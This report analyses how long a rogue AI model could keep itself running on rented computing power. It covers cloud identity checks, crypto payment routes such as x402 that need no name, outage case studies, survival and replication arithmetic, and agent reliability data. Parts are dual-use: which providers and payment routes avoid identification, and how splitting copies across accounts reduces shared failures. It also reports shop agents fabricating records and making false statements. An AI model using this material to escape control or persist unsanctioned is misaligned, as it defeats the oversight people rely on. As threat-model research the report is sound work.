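The provider would then have had to verify the customer's identity and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. It would also have needed procedures setting out when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if verification failed. The proposal covered free trials as well as paid accounts. It exempted customers whom the provider had determined, using reasonable diligence, to be American.

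The rule would have made sign-up harder for a rogue model, mainly by requiring the provider to form a reasonable belief about the customer's true identity. It defined a customer as an individual or an entity such as a company, so a model could not itself have been a customer. A human helper who opened an account under their own name would have passed the identity check. The records would then have helped the police find the helper, which was one of the proposal's stated purposes.

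The Commerce Department took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but has not put it into force. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on identifying cloud customers and one from October 2023 on AI. A U.S. government notice from March 2025 lists both orders and marks only the 2023 one as revoked by President Trump. The government could therefore probably still require identity checks under the 2021 order, but the proposal's separate duty to report the training of large AI models came from the revoked order.

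Later American measures on computing power have concentrated on China. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. In November 2026 BIS went further with a rule on data centres that give customers remote access to such chips. BIS (2026) said companies should not be able to get round restrictions on shipping chips by renting them in a third country.

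Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement that has applied since 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

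A rogue model on eight H100s would use about one per cent of that amount, and it would have no headquarters. The rule may still affect it indirectly, because data-centre operators now have a strong reason to find out where their corporate customers are based. Morrison Foerster advises them to review their customer checks. An operator that starts asking for company records may well ask every new customer.

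Broader checks have some support within the industry. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (8 December 2026) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would renew his call for a law requiring American cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI and to report suspicious behaviour. Smith presented the idea mainly as a way to limit harmful AI development by foreign rivals, and as extra protection around open-weight models. A reporting duty could hinder a rogue model more than a check at sign-up, because it would give providers a reason to keep monitoring customers.

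EU law does more to identify the holders of domain names than the customers who rent servers. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive adopted in 2022, requires registries and registrars to collect accurate details of each domain's holder, including a name, an email address and a telephone number, and to publish their procedures for verifying them. EU countries had until October 2024 to write this into national law, and many were late. The duty overlaps with ICANN's check that the holder's mailbox works, but it also covers the holder's name. NIS2 requires cloud providers and data centres to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but it does not set up a general system for identifying their customers.

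### Payments and accounts for AI agents

While governments consider stricter checks on who rents computing power, payment companies are making it easier for software to spend money. Several companies launched payment systems for AI agents in 2025. These systems differ mainly in whether an identified person must be responsible for each payment.

Card-based systems still rely on such a person. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programmes that let an agent pay with a token instead of the card number. The network can restrict the token to a particular agent and cancel it separately from the card. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets a customer buy from a shop inside a conversation with an AI assistant. The purchase is still charged to the customer's own payment method.

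Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, adds a digital statement called a mandate, which the user signs to set out what the agent may buy and within what limits. The user approves the final purchase if they are present, but the agent can also act later under a mandate signed in advance. A shop or bank can check the signature to see who authorised the payment.

These systems would help a rogue model only if it had an account holder's permission or had taken over the account. They could make upkeep easier for a model with a willing helper, who could authorise a monthly payment once and let the agent handle it from then on. They also give the helper, the card network and the bank a clear way to stop the payments.

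Cryptocurrency systems can do without the identified person. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, named after a long-unused web status code that means "payment required". It works as follows:

1. A program requests something from a website, such as a piece of data.
2. The website replies with the 402 code, a price and an address to pay.
3. The program signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep the value of a dollar, and repeats the request.
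4. The website checks the payment, directly or through another company, and sends what the program asked for.

The program needs a funded wallet, which is essentially a cryptographic key and a balance, but it doesn't need an account with the seller, a card or a name. For purchases of this kind, x402 removes several dependencies that an ordinary customer has to maintain, such as a valid card, paid invoices and a working password.

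Exchanges that convert ordinary money into stablecoins generally have to identify their customers, and so do many companies that hold wallets for customers. A program that earned stablecoins directly and kept its own key could avoid both kinds of company. The issuers of the main dollar stablecoins can freeze the balance at an address, but they have to know which one.

A payment protocol is also useful only where sellers accept it. AWS still requires an email address, a billing address and a telephone number at sign-up, and its GPU quota still starts at zero, however the customer intends to pay. The most relevant providers are those that rent out GPUs for a prepaid cryptocurrency balance and ask for little else. With them, a rogue model's only upkeep task could be keeping the balance above zero, though it would have no grace period if it failed.

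## How long unattended software lasts

Due dates and grace periods show when a neglected server could first lose a dependency, but not how often that happens or how long unattended software typically runs. Large, well-staffed organisations have gone offline because of an expired certificate or a faulty quota, yet many forgotten servers keep running for years.

### Four outages with routine causes

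At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services because a certificate had expired in software from its supplier, Ericsson. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), the report of an investigation by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Other operators used the same software. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported trouble at SoftBank in Japan, and the Cambridge researchers Daffron and Quantrill wrote that more than 11 countries were affected.

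A web server normally keeps running after its certificate expires. Ericsson had hardcoded this certificate into its software, which failed when the certificate expired. Nobody had warned O2 about it. O2 began its emergency procedures within 20 minutes, but finding a working fix took about 12 hours.

In October 2020, Google registered its user identification service with a new quota system, but parts of the old system stayed in place and wrongly recorded the service's usage as zero. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes Google's explanation that a grace period delayed the effect. When it ended, an automated tool cut the service's quota. The service could no longer update its account records, and it began rejecting logins because the records were out of date. The resulting outage, on 14 December, lasted 47 minutes. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google blames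 last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), it affected every Google service that requires a login, though some much more than others.

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost much of its computing in 2024 when Google Cloud automatically deleted the fund's private cloud (a dedicated group of servers). Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google staff left one field blank while setting up the private cloud. The system filled in a default term of one year, which nobody had intended. UniSuper got no warning before the deletion, because Google sent notices only for deletions that customers had requested. Members couldn't log in from 29 April until 15 May, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*.

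On 12 June 2025 another quota fault disrupted Google Cloud worldwide for three hours. In its first statement, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), Google blamed an invalid automated quota update that spread globally and caused its systems to reject external requests. The underlying fault was in code that Google had added two weeks earlier. Willison's *Google Cloud outage incident report* quotes the company's admission that the code lacked "appropriate error handling". Google had rolled out the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a policy change could trigger it.

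### What the outages would have meant for a rogue model

A rogue model that depended on these companies as a customer could have recovered from three of the four outages. It only had to keep retrying its failed requests until service returned, because Google's engineers repaired both Google failures, and O2 and Ericsson repaired the telephone network.

The UniSuper deletion, by contrast, would have destroyed an instance and its files without notice. UniSuper recovered because it had backups and people at both companies worked around the clock for days to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines. A lone instance could not have recovered this way, since the deletion would have stopped it too.

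O2 didn't know about the certificate, and UniSuper didn't know about the one-year term. None of these outages happened because somebody ignored a renewal reminder. An operator could have completed every task on its list and still lost service, so any list of a rogue model's upkeep tasks is probably incomplete.

Leaving software alone avoids the failures that changes and upkeep can cause. Both Google quota outages followed changes to systems that had been working. PortSwigger reported that Microsoft's online office software, Microsoft 365, was down for more than 14 hours after a system that routinely replaces cryptographic keys deleted one it should have kept.

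Software that nobody updates still depends on things other people change. Microsoft's *April 2026 industry-wide DigiCert Global Root CA (G1) distrust* (2026) warned that browsers and other platforms would stop trusting an old root certificate from 15 April 2026, which could cause errors on older systems. A separate Microsoft notice said that machines without the right root certificates by 15 March 2026 might have serious trouble exchanging email with its servers. Changes like these threaten a server that nobody has updated for a decade much more than a model that has been running for three months.

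### Systems that nobody looks after

Forgotten servers are common. In *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'*, Koomey and Taylor (2015) examined data on about 4,000 servers in company data centres and found that about 30 per cent were still switched on but had done no useful work for at least six months. In a larger sample two years later, they found the same was true of about a quarter of physical servers and 30 per cent of virtual machines.

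These servers had no users, but their owners were still paying for them. A company that pays one electricity bill for a whole data centre may never see what a single machine costs. A rogue model on rented GPUs would run up a separate bill, so it would be less likely to last. The closest match to these servers would be a copy running on a company's own hardware, or on a cloud account so large that nobody checks each charge.

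Software can also outlast something it depends on. In 2025 the security company watchTowr published a study of about 150 storage areas on Amazon's cloud that organisations had once used, often to distribute software, and then abandoned. The researchers re-registered the old names and received more than eight million requests in about two months, including requests for software updates and virtual machine images. Many programs had evidently kept running and requesting files long after the storage was gone. The study counted only requests, so it doesn't show how many neglected systems sent them.

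Web pages provide the best measurements over time. In *When Online Content Disappears*, the Pew Research Center (2024) took a large sample of pages that had existed between 2013 and 2023 and checked which still worked in October 2023. Of the pages from 2013, 38 per cent had gone. A steady loss would be about 4.7 per cent a year (0.953¹⁰ ≈ 0.62), but 8 per cent of the pages from 2023 had gone within months, so the loss was not steady.

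A quarter of the pages in the whole sample no longer worked. Most of the missing pages had belonged to websites that still existed, which suggests that somebody had removed or moved them. Only 9 per cent of all the pages had gone because the entire site was down, which is the more relevant figure for lapses. But a web page needs little upkeep, because the hosting company looks after the server and nobody has to pay for a dedicated processor.

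### Why these records don't give a failure rate

News coverage makes lapses look more typical than they are, because journalists write about outages that millions of people notice and rarely about forgotten servers that still work. The exceptions are servers of remarkable age, such as a file server that had run for 16 years without a restart when Ars Technica reported on it in 2013.

A news story about the failure of one unattended server does not show how common such failures are. If 1,000 unattended servers failed in a year, the failure rate would be 50 per cent if 2,000 had been at risk and 0.1 per cent if a million had, but a story about one of the failures would read the same in either case.

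Smaller lapses are less well documented. Pingoru's *Expired Certs* (2026), a page on a site that tracks companies' service notices, records a critical incident on 14 October 2026 at Anodot, which sells monitoring software. Three days later, according to Pingoru's *SSL certificate errors on mail.noip.com* (2026), an expired certificate disrupted email at No-IP, whose main business is domain names. Both companies had staff and customers to spot the fault, but when an abandoned server's certificate expires, there may be no service notice.

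Surveys of idle servers have the opposite bias, because they count only machines that are still on and miss those that went down, for example when the owner's card expired. Pew avoided this problem by starting with pages known to have existed and checking how many were left. A similar study of rented servers would be much better evidence on rogue AI persistence, but nobody seems to have published one.

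Even for a prominent outage, outsiders may not learn whether the cause was routine. Microsoft 365 failed on 31 August 2026 and did not fully recover until 3 September, according to Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow*. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) published a reader's error message naming an expired certificate, and concluded that Microsoft had forgotten to renew it. Microsoft blamed a "core authentication configuration", according to ITPro's *The Microsoft 365 outage explained*, and Microsoft's public summary didn't mention a certificate. The error message could have described the cause or only a side effect.

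### The first deadline that nothing meets

Software that gets no attention at all lasts until the first deadline that no automatic process meets, unless something else breaks sooner. If the deadlines fall after t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₖ days, the longest it can last is the smallest of them:

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

A server with a year left on its domain, a certificate that renews automatically and prepaid credit for three weeks will last three weeks. If the operator switches to automatic payment from a card that is valid for three more years, the domain will expire first, and the server could last a year. If the server doesn't need a domain, it could last until the card expires.

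How long unattended software lasts can depend more on the hosting arrangement than on how well it is maintained. An idle server in a company's own data centre may have no deadline of its own for years, whereas a GPU rented with prepaid credit has one within days or weeks, when the credit runs out. This difference partly reconciles the records.

### Getting through a year of upkeep

A rogue model would presumably try to meet its deadlines, so its survival would depend on how reliably it met them. Suppose it has n upkeep tasks a year and completes each with probability p. If the tasks succeed or fail independently and every failure is fatal, its chance of surviving the year is pⁿ.

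All the inputs are illustrative. Forty tasks might consist of 12 monthly bills, 12 certificate renewals, 12 provider messages that need an answer and four software updates. The table shows the chance of completing different numbers of tasks without a failure.

| Number of tasks | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |
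| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Small differences in reliability greatly affect how long an agent lasts. An agent that has 40 tasks a year and a 95 per cent success rate on each will have its first failure after about six months on average. At 99 per cent, the average is two and a half years. To have an even chance of surviving the year, the agent needs a success rate of about 98.3 per cent, and for a 90 per cent chance it needs about 99.7 per cent.

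Over ninety days the same agent would have about ten tasks, and even with 95 per cent reliability on each it would be more likely than not to keep running. A model can therefore persist for three months with reliability that would probably be too low for a year.

The agent can also improve its chances by doing fewer tasks itself. If automatic payments and a certificate client reliably handle the bills and renewals, the agent has 16 of the 40 tasks left, and its chance of surviving a year at p = 0.95 rises from 13 to 44 per cent.

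### When there is time to try again

The formula is too pessimistic in treating every failure as fatal. Cloud providers often allow weeks for a late payment, and a well-timed certificate renewal leaves room for several attempts. With r independent attempts at each task, the chance of surviving the year becomes:

(1 − (1 − p)ʳ)ⁿ

At p = 0.95, all three attempts at a task fail with probability 0.05³, or one time in 8,000. The chance of surviving 40 tasks is about 13 per cent with one attempt per task, 90 per cent with two and 99.5 per cent with three. If these assumptions held, an agent that made mistakes fairly often could keep a server running for years.

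The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, because whatever made the first one fail may make the others fail too. *Certificate renewed but still expired* (2026), by 12happy, a company that sells website monitoring, describes how a renewal program can save a new certificate to disk while the web server keeps using the old one in memory. The program logs a success, and running it again changes nothing. Somebody has to check which certificate visitors receive, then make the server load the new one.

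This may have happened to British Airways in November 2026, when its in-flight Wi-Fi reportedly failed because of an expired certificate. One person who checked the address found a certificate issued on 25 October and suspected that nobody had reloaded the server since. 12happy notes that the cause is unknown.

A few persistent faults undo much of the benefit of retrying. Suppose one task in a hundred has a fault that defeats every attempt, and the remaining failures are random. An agent that gets 95 per cent of tasks right the first time would have only about a 67 per cent chance of surviving 40 tasks, even with three attempts at each. More attempts would hardly help, because the agent would need to diagnose the fault, which is a different skill from repeating a known procedure.

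A grace period is also useless to an operator who doesn't know it has begun. Google had a grace period before its 2020 outage but didn't correct the quota in time. UniSuper and O2 received no warning, so they had no chance to try to fix the problem before their outages.

### Copies that replace one another

The arithmetic so far covers one instance, but a lineage can last if new copies appear quickly enough to replace those that stop. A birth–death model, which biologists use for small populations, describes this process. Each copy starts new working copies at an average rate b and stops working at an average rate d. The model assumes that copies act independently and that both rates stay constant.

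Call q the probability that a lineage beginning with one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either that it stops, with probability d/(b + d), or that it starts another copy, with probability b/(b + d). If it stops, the lineage is over. If it copies itself, there are two copies, and the lineage dies out only if the descendants of both do, which has probability q². Therefore:

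q = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d)) × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and q = d/b is the correct one when b is greater than d. A lineage that begins with n copies dies out only if all n branches do, so its probability of extinction is (d/b)ⁿ. When d is greater than or equal to b, extinction is certain, however many copies the lineage begins with.

For illustration, let b be 0.5 a month, so that a copy starts a new one every two months on average, and let d be 0.3 a month, so that a copy lasts just over three months on average. The probability of eventual extinction is then 60 per cent starting with one copy and 0.6 per cent starting with ten. The next table keeps b at 0.5 and changes d.

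| Rate at which copies stop (d, a month) | Extinction from one copy | Extinction from ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | Less than 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.45 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 100% |

Lineages that die out usually do so early. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.3, a lineage that begins with one copy has a 40 per cent chance of dying out within three months and a 58 per cent chance within a year. Few of the lineages that survive the first year ever die out. A single instance that never copied itself would have a 59 per cent chance of stopping within three months and a 97 per cent chance within a year.

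The model also shows that obstacles can end a lineage even if no single copy faces an impassable barrier. An obstacle may stop only some copies, or only slow the creation of new ones, but the lineage will die out if this lowers b to the level of d or raises d to the level of b. A modest change in cost or difficulty has a large effect when b and d are close, but little effect when they are far apart, as in the first row of the table.

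The assumption of constant rates favors the lineage, because every extra copy costs money. In the example, the expected number of copies is 11 times larger after a year. At $1,460 a month for one GPU, 11 copies would cost about $16,000 a month. A lineage with a fixed income would eventually have to stop growing.

Any lineage with a permanent ceiling on its size eventually dies out, because a run of bad luck removes every copy. How long this takes depends heavily on the ceiling. With the same rates, a lineage that starts with three copies and can never afford a fourth lasts about 14 months on average, while one that starts with ten and can never exceed ten lasts about 21 years. Three single-GPU copies cost roughly $4,400 a month and ten cost $14,600, so with a little over three times the income, the expected life is about 18 times as long.

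### Failures that copies share

These long lifetimes assume that copies fail independently. A shared account, payment card or bug could stop every copy at once. If we model such failures as happening at an average rate of c per month, the chance that none happens within t months is e^(−ct), regardless of the number of copies.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that c is 0.05 a month, or one shared failure every 20 months on average. Ten copies with the earlier rates would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of dying out within a year without shared failures, and about a 45 per cent chance with them. Dividing the copies into two groups of five, with separate accounts and cards, would reduce the chance to about 24 per cent, even if neither group could replace the other.

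UniSuper kept duplicate systems in two locations to protect against a failure at either one. According to UniSuper (2024), the deletion removed both because they belonged to the same subscription. The backups survived because they were outside that subscription, and those held with another provider limited the loss of data. Google Cloud later added that the backups in Google's own storage were also unharmed, as were UniSuper's other private clouds.

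Separate customers can also share a failure if they have the same supplier. In October 2026 GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names and certificates, revoked 403,643 certificates because of an error in its documentation. Antipov's *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (2026) reported that government websites were among those that browsers stopped trusting. One customer, the software firm Etail Solutions, said that nobody had compromised its certificate but that it still had to install a new one (Pingoru, *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked*, 2026). Copies of a rogue model that served the public using certificates from one authority would have faced the same risk, even if each copy had its own account.

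Having many servers can give little protection against a bug they all share. Microsoft (2026) attributed an outage on 12 November 2026 to a dormant Windows defect in the servers that handle connections to its email service. The defect was specific to the configuration those servers used, and it made them unresponsive under heavy load. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reported effects in 74 countries.

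Copies of a rogue model would share their weights and probably their scaffold, so if one copy misread a provider's request for information, the others would probably misread it in the same way. Moving to a different provider wouldn't remove that weakness. Changing the scaffold or running a different model might, but would add software to maintain.

Shared dependencies can also prevent copies from detecting a failure they might otherwise repair. According to the copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a ticketing software company, some Google customers received no warning during the June 2025 outage because their monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and failed too. A lineage that relied on one copy to monitor the others would need to keep that copy with a different provider, and somebody or something would have to maintain that account as well.

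## How well AI agents do upkeep

An agent that looks after a server has to be able to renew a certificate, pay a bill or repair a fault. It also has to remember, perhaps months later, that the next job is due, and have the money to pay for it. Giving each chore a single success rate, such as the 95 or 99 per cent in the earlier examples, hides the differences between these abilities. Current models are very good at single technical tasks. Their record over long runs is more mixed, and few have had to earn the money to cover their own costs.

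### Doing one task

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled human takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

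Most upkeep takes far less than 27 hours. Replacing a payment card takes minutes, and even renewing a certificate by hand usually took one to three hours. If only task length mattered, AI agents could easily do nearly every chore.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives less favorable figures for the company's own agents. It estimates how often they finish, without human help, the tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to its users.

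Monitoring a training run is much like looking after a server, since the agent has to watch a long process and notice problems. About one in five assignments still failed or needed human help. A rogue model could usually install free inference software instead of writing serving code from scratch, so the 25% figure is less of an obstacle than it seems.

OpenAI's agents are also improving. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the same period, so some of the gain may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

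Agents have reached a 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks, but agents at OpenAI finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks there. These results come from different models, but the work also differs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR horizons from scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone to complete.

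Some upkeep is well specified and easy to check, and some takes judgement. An agent that renews a certificate can check the result by connecting to the server. An agent that answers a hosting company's question about unusual traffic has to judge what to say, and may not learn for days whether its answer was good enough. Models are weaker at this second kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

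Repairing a live system falls in between. In February 2025, when IBM researchers released ITBench, a benchmark of computer operations, agents resolved about 14% of its server incidents. That result is too old to be a good guide to current models. More recently, The Rundown AI reported that Anthropic had described Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing it and testing the repair before asking an engineer whether to deploy it. A rogue model could deploy the repair without asking, but then no engineer would be there to catch a bad one.

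### From 50% to 99% reliability

An agent may need to succeed at 98% or 99% of its chores to keep a server running for a year. A 50% horizon is very little help in judging which tasks a model can do that reliably.

METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and k measures how steeply the curve falls, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

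P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

The 50% horizon alone doesn't fix k, so two models with the same 50% horizon can differ enormously on short tasks. Knowing the 80% horizon as well, T₈₀, makes it possible to extend the curve to 99%:

T₉₉ = T₅₀ × (T₈₀/T₅₀)^3.31

The exponent is ln 99 / ln 4. The table applies this formula to a 50% horizon of 27 hours and four assumed 80% horizons.

| Assumed 80% horizon | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
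|---|---|
| 9 hours | 42 minutes |
| 5.4 hours | 8 minutes |
| 2.7 hours | 47 seconds |
| 2 hours | 17 seconds |

Two agents with the same 27-hour horizon can differ greatly in reliability on short tasks. One might almost never fail at a half-hour chore, while the other might be too unreliable to pay an invoice. In February 2026, METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and just over one hour at 80%. The ratio between these two horizons is close to the one in the table's bottom row.

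The figures in the right-hand column are only rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. An agent may therefore be about as likely to fail at a two-minute chore as at a 30-minute one.

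Even the 50% horizons are rough estimates. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a later estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% after finding a mistake in its analysis. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth barely changed.

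The growth of these horizons matters more than their exact starting point. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, a 99% horizon of 47 seconds would grow to about eight minutes in a year.

A 50% success rate can reflect consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This consistency helps an agent with repetitive chores. An agent that can pay a particular provider's invoice once can probably do so every month until the provider changes something, though one that fails may not succeed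 by trying again.

Time horizons don't measure memory. A model with a 27-hour horizon may be able to run unattended for more or less than 27 hours. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A year of upkeep is mostly a series of separate tasks like these, but it is harder because days or weeks pass between them.

### Running for months

The best evidence on long runs comes from experiments in which agents run shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI testing company, restocked the shelves and posed as the wholesaler. Claudius lost money, mainly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for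 them.

In the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran the business with better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business expanded to New York and London and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agents still needed "a great deal of human support", including physical work and help getting out of awkward deals with customers. Claudius was also given no way to buy anything itself, so that a human would check each purchase. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an agent can reliably pay its own bills for months.

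Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation of a vending machine business. The agent has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2, and these tasks are all easy on any one day. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and it rarely recovered from them. A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and starts the agent with $500. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000.

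Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn more than $60,000 in that simulated year. To persist, though, an agent only has to avoid running out of money, which the leading models could do in simulation by early 2026.

The AI Village, a project by the non-profit Sage, gives agents less structure. Since April 2025, several models, each with its own computer, have worked on shared goals for a few hours a day while the public watches. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000 in roughly a month. Viewers could talk to the agents during that period, so the total was not the result of the models' work alone.

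Andon Labs moved to a full-sized shop in April 2026. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, received $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

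In all these experiments, people supplied the agent's computing power, maintained the accounts and could restart the software after a fault. An agent's mistakes could therefore ruin its shop without shutting down the agent itself. A rogue model managing its own server would not have that protection.

### How long runs go wrong

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. A month of shopkeeping produces more text than that, so Claudius had to keep notes and consult them. It did not always keep to its decisions. After an employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a discount when they made up nearly all of the shop's customers, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

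In the original Vending-Bench tests, agents often failed because they misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then reasoned from the mistake. Limited memory is probably not the main cause of the failures, since Andon Labs found no clear link between when a run failed and when the context window filled up.

False beliefs did the most damage. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly decided that its business had failed and tried to close it. When the $2 daily fee continued, the agent wrote to the FBI to report the charge as a financial crime. An agent that treated a hosting bill this way would soon lose its server.

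Claudius had a similar episode on 31 March and 1 April 2025. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person who would deliver products in a blue blazer. Its notes from that time also recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Claudius returned to normal after deciding that it had all been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what started or ended the episode.

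An invented note is particularly dangerous for upkeep because it can mislead every later check that relies on it. If an agent writes "January invoice paid" when the payment failed, and it trusts its notes, it will miss the unpaid bill even if it looks for one every day. It would need to check the provider's billing page. Claudius also made up payment details, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that did not exist.

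Adding a second agent doesn't necessarily help. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic says they ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Agents in the AI Village also repeated things other agents had made up, and once spent hours on a contact list that did not exist.

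Some of these problems have become less common. Newer versions of Claudius researched prices and delivery times before making an offer, and more forceful prompts stopped the all-night conversations. Anthropic found that making the agent follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. It also gave Claudius a tool for setting reminders, which deals with forgotten dates more directly than a better model would.

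Agents have remained easy to manipulate. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test Claudius, they talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A model would rarely encounter hostile customers when renewing a server, but it would meet some if it earned money by dealing with strangers.

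Newer agents still make false statements. Luna, an AI store manager, ran on models from Anthropic and Google. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that Luna made false statements about what the shop had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

### Earning the money

At $2 per GPU per hour, an agent that pays for its own compute must earn $1,460 a month beyond its other expenses to rent one GPU, or $11,680 to rent eight.

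The shops' results give little reason to think that their agents could have paid for their own computing power. In one message, Seymour Cash put revenue at $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000. (It also gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.) Even if the goods had cost nothing, that revenue would have paid for less than two months on one GPU. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who had an unusual interest in buying from an AI. Anthropic's published instructions for the first phase include an hourly fee for physical labour but no charge for computing power.

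Luna's shop sold to the public and had to pay real rent. It took in only about $2,000 in its first weeks, and The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described it as "limping along". Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the shop opened, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local report that it had no customers and was losing money fast.

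A rogue model would be more likely to sell digital work than to run a boutique on an expensive street, which is a hard way to make money. Success at software tasks should help with digital work, but a freelance programmer also has to find clients, agree on what they want and get paid. These tasks are more like the ones Claudius did badly than the ones METR measures.

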